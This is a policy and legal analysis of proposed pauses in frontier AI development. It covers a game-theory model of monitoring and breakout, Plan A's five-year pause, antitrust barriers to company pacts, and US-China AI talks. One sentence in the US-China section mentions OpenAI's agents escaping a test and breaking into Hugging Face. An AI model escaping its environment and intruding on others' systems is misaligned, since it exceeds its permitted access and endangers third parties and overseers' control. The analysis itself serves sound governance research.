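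The share matters for policy because it affects which measures would lengthen the window. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion (his stand-in for keeping algorithms secret) adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity (his stand-in for hardware restrictions) adds 1.3 months. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing American development would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or to imitate by training on their outputs.

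If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the same equation gives its catch-up time. The result depends on when the follower resumes, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. After two years, the follower's research capacity has quadrupled, so its own research contributes nearly as much as diffusion from the first month, and it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The capability gap when it resumes is the same as when the pause began, so anyone who had watched only the two countries' models would think nothing had changed.

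### The price of deterrence

Gan next asks whether two governments would sign such an agreement and keep it. His game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If monitoring exposes a lone cheater within the response window, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme.

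Before subtracting the cost of monitoring, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful breakout gives the cheater 3.2 and the other country 0.6. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race.

The payoffs are calculated from invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, of which it expects half in an open race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

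Monitoring achieves nothing unless the threat to restart is credible. A country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 0.6 if it waits and 1.0, the payoff of an open race, if it restarts. With these values it restarts. A country more afraid of catastrophe might not, because restarting also makes catastrophe more likely.

Deterring a breakout does not require certain detection. If monitoring would expose a cheater at an average rate of *m* times a month, it does so within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). An exposed cheater ends up in the race it could have had anyway. Write *T* for the value of a successful breakout, *C* for pausing together and *R* for racing. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as *m* is at least ξ/*w*, where

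ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, in the example. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

They will pay for it only if the agreement still leaves them better off than a race. If each unit of *m* costs a country η, cooperation is possible only when

ηξ/*w* ≤ *C* − *R*

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the countries differ, the monitoring must deter the one that is harder to deter, and each must still gain from the agreement after paying its share. In the example, η is 27 and the gain is 1.5.

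| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

Monitoring breaks even in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, it could still deter a breakout, but neither country would think it worthwhile. Even before then, racing remains an equilibrium, because monitoring only turns the game into an assurance problem.

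At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that would deter a rational rival would expose only 32% of breakouts in time. The other 68% would succeed, so the agreement holds only because a rational rival would not try. A government that wanted to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would need *m* to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. That would cost 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth. Officials who plan for a reckless rival, or one that has miscalculated, would therefore reject a deal that is stable in the model.

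### What depends on the numbers

Some of Gan's conclusions follow from the model's structure. A follower that relies on copying needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests. If its research capacity keeps growing while the frontier stands still, the catch-up time shrinks towards zero. If costs and gains stay fixed, monitoring must then eventually become too expensive, but this would not hold if monitoring became cheaper fast enough or cooperation became more valuable.

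Changing one assumption at a time greatly shifts the date when cooperation ends. Even the initial 12 months is an assumption, since Gan chose the values of *a* and δ to reproduce it. He stresses that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or the risk of catastrophe.

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
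| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The leader's window shrinks as well | Month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never begins |

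The result for cheaper monitoring depends partly on the pause's length. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader was due to resume.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable, though it doesn't change how quickly the follower catches up. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a full 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6, so the countries can tolerate a window as short as 5.44 months instead of 6.89.

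One of the weakest assumptions is how long the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to catch up, but he fixes this response time at 12 months, even though the leader's chips also accumulate. If a leader's breakout instead becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress from the starting level, the leader becomes harder to deter from cheating than the follower, and cooperation ends in month 12.4.

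The 75% catastrophe probability can make cheating impossible to deter early in the pause. The AI Futures Project gave this figure "for the sake of example", as the risk of an AI takeover when development runs at full speed. Gan uses it to simulate the risks of different policies, while the game uses much lower risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. When he puts the simulated risks into the game, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters a cheater. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, and cooperation can last from then until month 10.4.

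A lower risk does not help either. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately. Greater danger makes the agreement more valuable, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, but it also makes each side less willing to enforce it by racing.

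Two further assumptions concern winning. In the model, the follower wins once it passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, however, a follower that cheats unanswered for all 36 months still loses the longer race. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something irreversible. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. Without the assumption, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%.

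The model leaves out domestic politics and counts monitoring only as an expense, ignoring the secrets that inspectors might take home. Both omissions make the agreement look easier than it would be. But the game covers a single round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew the pause many times would have more to lose by cheating. The month in which cooperation ends in the model therefore does not predict how long a treaty would last, but the model gives negotiators a good reason to ask how much time they would have to respond to cheating in the pause's final year as well as in its first.

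### Plan A's five-year pause

The question is pressing for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes a far longer pause. Its central proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies must publish their research.

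Extending Gan's equation with the same numbers gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after three years, two months after four and just over one month after five. For cooperation to last through a pause that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what it does in the example. Towards the end, the leader would have to detect a breakout and restart within about five weeks.

Plan A differs from Gan's example in ways that could make this better or worse. It pauses at the top of Gan's scale, where research is ten times as productive with the same compute, but a six-month lag is also a much wider gap. Publishing research would also narrow the gap between the two countries. If they were exactly equal, a cheater would be ahead from the first day, so the outcome would depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation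 in Gan's example lasts until month 12.4, but if it is six months, cooperation never begins.

The biggest difference is in the compute a cheater could use. Gan's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on because the follower can secretly use a growing stock of chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, reports an estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or roughly 100,000 of today's 20 million or so frontier chips. If inspectors kept this hidden stock from growing, γ would be zero and the catch-up time would stay the same however long the pause lasted.

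A small project can still be dangerous because it can copy others' progress. The follower in Gan's example does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and gets the rest of its progress through diffusion. Plan A makes copying easy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing all training code and algorithms would leak about 38% of total progress to covert projects, versus 7% if auditors worked in near-total isolation. It puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement's members, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20%. The team has little confidence in its modelling of such projects. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and says that many team members had different intuitions.

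The same author thinks an open breakdown is the bigger danger, and cites a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Plan A lets compute grow so that companies can use safer but less efficient methods. If the deal failed, both countries would return to racing with far more chips than they had before, a stock the author calls "dry tinder".

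Plan A's remedy is to build the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy them as it withdrew, and both would fall back on a smaller reserve of compute agreed in advance. This directly addresses the cause of Gan's shrinking window, because the chips accumulated during the pause would be destroyed if it collapsed. But it is a lot to expect of two governments that have not yet agreed to slow down at all. Each would have to put its most valuable infrastructure within its rival's reach, then destroy it in a crisis instead of trying to keep it.

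### Limits defined by breakout time

An agreement could also base its limits on a minimum breakout time. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from an estimated two or three months.

The parties to an AI agreement would first decide which capability they could not tolerate, such as full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help an individual carry out a mass-casualty attack. They would then choose how long a well-resourced cheater should need to reach it, and restrict models and chips accordingly. The stronger the models they permitted, the fewer chips they could allow.

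This approach addresses a weakness of any fixed cap on capability. In Gan's scenario, AI passes the halfway point of the scale after 15 of the 18 months. A cheater running at the leader's full speed could therefore reach the top three months after breaking a pause set at that point, so such a pause is less cautious than it sounds. A cheater with the follower's much slower research would need about 15 months at the start of the pause, but only about five after two years if its compute kept growing. To keep the breakout time constant, the authorities would have to cut the number of chips or withdraw the most capable models.

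However, setting the limit further back could hinder safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that safety researchers need capable AI systems, both as assistants and as objects of study, and that work on much weaker models may not apply to later ones. On this view, a pause that starts too early could use up political support without making the world safer.

Breakout time is also much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Engineers can calculate how quickly a given number of centrifuges will enrich a given stock. A cheater's progress in AI would depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and each improvement may speed up the next. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, parties that need one year of warning have to aim for three. Adding that margin might mean deleting models already in use, but they could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

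Rivals would probably argue about the estimate too. An inspector can measure a training run or count chips, but can't measure how many months a rival needs to make a discovery. Breakout time therefore works better as a basis for setting compute caps than as a rule for inspectors to enforce. The parties could agree on a minimum breakout time, derive the caps from it and tighten them whenever the estimate fell.

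Tightening the caps still requires consent. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even an emergency cut soon lapses without American and Chinese approval. If either government were losing interest in the pause, it could withhold its approval and let the breakout time shrink without breaking any rule.

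## Agreements among companies and competition law

A treaty to pause training requires two willing governments. The few companies at the frontier could act sooner by agreeing among themselves to pause, but American antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A company that joined an illegal agreement could owe its customers three times the damage it caused them.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

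Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this wording would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court has long held that the section covers only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, looking at the agreement's nature, history and purpose and weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or automatically. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made one, the court does not consider their reasons or any benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight lists four kinds: agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids and restrict output.

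If a town's three bakeries agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves, bread becomes scarcer and more expensive, and a court will not consider whether the bakers wanted to reduce obesity. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court that classified the pause as a bare output restriction, like the bakers' agreement, would not consider how dangerous AI is.

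Precedent gives the developers a little support for arguing that a joint pause is not illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football because sport cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some things. The NCAA, which had imposed the cap, still lost. Developers would find the argument harder to make, since each can build a model without the others.

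Good motives are not much of a defense either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might have given the defendants better lawyers. Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies more favorably if they invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable, an arrangement that is lawful largely because it involves no agreement to pause.

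### The engineers' safety defence

Developers could lose even under the rule of reason, because a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public.

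The Supreme Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and rejected it without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had already judged that competition improves products, including their safety, and that courts may not ask whether competition is bad for a particular industry.

Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might treat them more leniently because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so only the scale of the danger sets AI apart, and the Court's reasoning made no exception for scale.

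A developer might do better to argue that a pause helps competition itself, for instance by giving customers more reliable models. It would then have to explain why it could not offer more reliable models on its own.

### Evidence of an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that slows down by itself does not violate it, even if it hopes that others will follow, and rivals may generally watch and imitate each other. The legal trouble begins with the features that make a reciprocal pause believable, which Felstead considers the central difficulty:

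- *Commitment.* A signed promise makes rivals more confident that a company will stop. It is also the agreement that a plaintiff has to prove.
- *Notification.* Companies need to know when to pause. Their notices show that each company's conduct depends on the others'.
- *Verification.* Inspection reports reassure rivals, and they record what the companies agreed and who kept to it.
- *Penalties.* A fine deters cheating and shows that the companies considered themselves bound.

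Almost any document that could persuade a company to pause by assuring it that its rival will do the same would also help a plaintiff in a competition lawsuit. Companies can lower their legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but their rivals then have little reason to pause.

Even an offer that nobody accepts carries some risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can pursue a company for inviting its rivals to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to explain the terms on which the company would end a price war. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others did is similar in that it also depends on what rivals do. But Valassis was trying to raise prices, and an offer about safety might fare better.

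### Four arrangements compared

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how a pause ties the companies together.

| Arrangement | What ties the companies together | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Public knowledge of what others do | Low | Nobody has to follow |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | The auditor's findings | Moderate | Depends on the auditor's power to stop work |
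| Formal pact | Mutual promises and penalties | High, and possibly illegal per se | A company may pay the fine and continue |
| Compliance with a statute | The law | Low | Needs a legislature to act |

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test at one company also stops work on similar models at other companies. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend than a pact among the companies if each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failure still reduces another's output, so a court could treat the contracts as a single hub-and-spoke agreement with the auditor as the hub.

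Recent cases about pricing software suggest where courts might draw the line. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals court rulings on software that sets prices for competing businesses. Both rulings depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' private information. The claim could proceed if it did, but failed if the software used each client's data separately.

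By analogy, an auditor that judged each company only on its own models would face fairly little legal risk. An auditor that told company B to stop because of a confidential result at company A would face much more, yet a reciprocal pause depends on that kind of instruction. Holland & Knight notes that companies can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with anyone, but the legal risk returns once rivals share the evaluators' findings. Publishing the findings would probably be safer than passing them privately to rivals.

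The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the New York State Assembly requested in September would be a formal pact, the riskiest of the four. The Assembly's letter is not law, so companies that complied with it would have no legal protection.

A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. *United States*, Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, reports that several bipartisan bills in Congress would create independent audits and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but that none had become law by late November. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but none of these requirements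 limits training.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also known as xAI), accusing them of colluding to slow AI development. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September.

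The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing, training, or release dates. Each company could still slow down on its own. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

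The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that it treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter from employees of the frontier companies as a sign that coordination began earlier.

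The plaintiffs rely most on a sequence of remarks about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If a court accepts this, companies will have a reason not to ask whether a safety agreement is legal.

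The evidence of an agreement to slow down is thin. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, since similar behaviour alone may come from independent decisions. Public approval of a rival's proposal is stronger evidence than similar behaviour, but the replies in September set no rate, cap or date. The only specific commitment OpenAI matched was to admit evaluators, which restricts nobody's output. OpenAI could also attribute its pauses to the incidents that preceded them. Lehane's remark may be the most useful to the plaintiffs because it points to private contacts, whose records they could demand if the case proceeds.

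Harm is also difficult to show, because six days after the alleged agreement, subscribers had barely had time to receive a worse product. But the plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, so the case could test whether the engineers' precedent applies to AI, if it gets that far.

In October SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate. The refusal does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything, or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

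Other plaintiffs want courts to order a slowdown. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that on 12 November a group of non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing new models. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Obeying a court order, like obeying a statute, is not a conspiracy, so an order in the non-profits' case could halt five companies at once without any agreement among them. The suits by Florida and the eight states name only OpenAI, so they would halt only that company.

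### What enforcers have said

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay, which would let companies discuss a pause. To carry one out, they would need immunity for the agreement itself.

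Current and former enforcers have mostly been sceptical. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, collects their statements:

- *Andrew Ferguson,* the FTC's chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be building a barrier against competitors.
- *Stanley Woodward,* who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.
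- *Lina Khan,* a former chair of the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.
- *Jonathan Kanter,* a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate work on safety because the law does not prohibit it.

These reassurances are narrower than they seem. Joint testing and warnings about security flaws are probably legal already, but none of the four said that rivals may agree to train more slowly. Kanter also argued that companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is plausible for defects that drive customers away, but less plausible for a danger to everyone, because a careful company bears the disadvantage of waiting while its rivals share the benefit.

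Ferguson's view is particularly important. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that he has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is a vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence.

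### The dispute over an exemption

The best argument for a narrow exemption is that the law lets a company pause alone and fall behind, which achieves little, but forbids it from making its pause conditional on a rival's. Felstead adds that the prospect of a lawsuit deters even companies that would eventually win, because they face years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

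In the assurance game, a moderate legal risk could prevent a pause that both companies want. Let *x* be the legal cost that each company expects from a mutual pause, which reduces the pause's value from 4 to 4 − *x*. Pausing is the better choice only when the chance that the rival will pause is at least 2/(3 − *x*). If *x* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 67% to 80%. If *x* is 1, a company would have to be certain that its rival will pause, and above 1 it always does better by racing.

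Opponents reply that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and an agreement to do less of it could save the leaders money and spare them the risk that a rival overtakes them. If they also persuaded the government to make their standards compulsory, newcomers would have to follow rules that the incumbents had written. This is why Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

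The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which gives opponents of an exemption some support. Another feared that if safety could justify less competition, other social goals would soon do so too. The Chamber does not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey is weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

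Congress could meet part of the objection by drafting the exemption tightly. It could require government approval of each agreement, set an expiry date, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and apply the limits only to training runs far larger than a newcomer could afford. The leading companies would still stay ahead during the pause, but they would under any effective pause, including one that Congress imposed. Private companies would also still choose the terms, which is a good reason to prefer a pause imposed by statute if Congress is willing to pass one.

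### Routes that already exist

Companies can cooperate on safety without waiting for Congress to act. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing avenues leave them more room to do so than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. However, these avenues suit joint research and the exchange of warnings much better than they suit a pause.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would be valuable, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so subscribers could still sue over a pact that both agencies tolerated. The company must also describe the arrangement in detail in its request, which gives those plaintiffs a clear account of it.

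General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department is reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement by the two agencies, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could help developers warn each other about a model that escapes its test environment. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement covered technical data, not output or strategic plans, and the pace of training involves both output and strategy. Courts may find guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it.

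The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection to a narrower range of activities. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government in time can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A joint safety laboratory could qualify, but a pause probably could not, because the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development.

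Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection than any of these routes. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the president initiated. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would do. The Trump administration has used the section twice, to expand the production of munitions and the supply of nuclear energy. A president could try to use it for a pause, but no published court decision defines its limits, and both earlier uses were meant to increase output.

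### The same pact in Europe

EU law would probably be no more lenient. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission does not need to prove a formal agreement, since coordinated conduct or an exchange of information can be enough. The firm was writing about pricing algorithms, but the same rule would apply to companies that slowed down after telling each other their plans.

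Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that a pause meets the first two conditions by making models safer. A pause works only if every frontier company joins, but the last condition would then be hard to satisfy. An American exemption would not protect the companies from the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

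## Bargaining between the United States and China

Only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could bind developers in China, because an American statute or a pact among American companies would not apply to them. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first results came from a three-day summit in Washington in September. On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is due to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems more capable than people. The fact sheet also announced a channel for contact about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to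 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in November, before another summit in Shenzhen. The Indian newspaper Mint reports four aims: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each government warn the other of serious incidents. Sharing testing practice is the aim most relevant to a pause, because a halt triggered by a failed test requires a test that both sides accept.

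Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for more coordination against AI's safety risks so that AI always remains under human control. In Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

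Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA, a US government broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks includes this. In 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but neither government has published a text of it that the other could cite.

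| Commitment | Form | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | White House fact sheet | What it will negotiate, if anything |
| Incident channel, September | Announced by both governments | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Action plan for "strategic stability", November | Chinese official account | What it will contain on AI |
| People involved in military decisions, November | Bessent's description | Which decisions, and how to check |
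| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's description | Everything |

None of these commitments limits training, compute or automated AI research, but the incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But each government would choose what to report through the channel, so it could not replace inspections.

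### What each government says about slowing down

Beijing's first response to the American calls for a slowdown came on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said that China takes the risks of AI seriously and that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026),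 he also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance and believes no single country or company can solve the problem alone.

Guo neither accepted nor rejected a reciprocal slowdown. He was replying to an essay that also called for Washington to restrict China's access to chips, so it is hard to tell how Beijing would respond to a proposal without that demand. The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

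Trump's position has been less steady. On 13 September he played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". VOA reports that he has also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" while saying that "we have to watch it". By November he was announcing joint rules, though he would have seemed an unlikely partner for any a week after Amodei's essay. He may have meant only the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments had agreed on in September.

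The governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Beijing prefers the United Nations, while Washington prefers to deal with Beijing directly. They could compromise by agreeing on a draft between themselves and then taking it to other states, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The two superpowers submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in 1967, other states amended them, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968.

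### Shared dangers and a divided prize

Both governments have a reason to agree on dangers that would harm them both, whichever country's system caused them. The clearest case is loss of control over AI, which both Xi and Bessent have named. Another is misuse by others, such as terrorists using a model to design a pathogen. A third is accidental war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

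Dominance is different because each government hopes to achieve it and fears that the other will. A pause therefore has to settle which advantages each country keeps, and this depends largely on its design. Washington has reason to prefer that each country stop where it is, since the United States would then keep its lead of roughly seven months, minus whatever Chinese developers could still gain by copying. Beijing has reason to prefer letting both countries train up to a common ceiling at the present American level, since China could then legally catch up.

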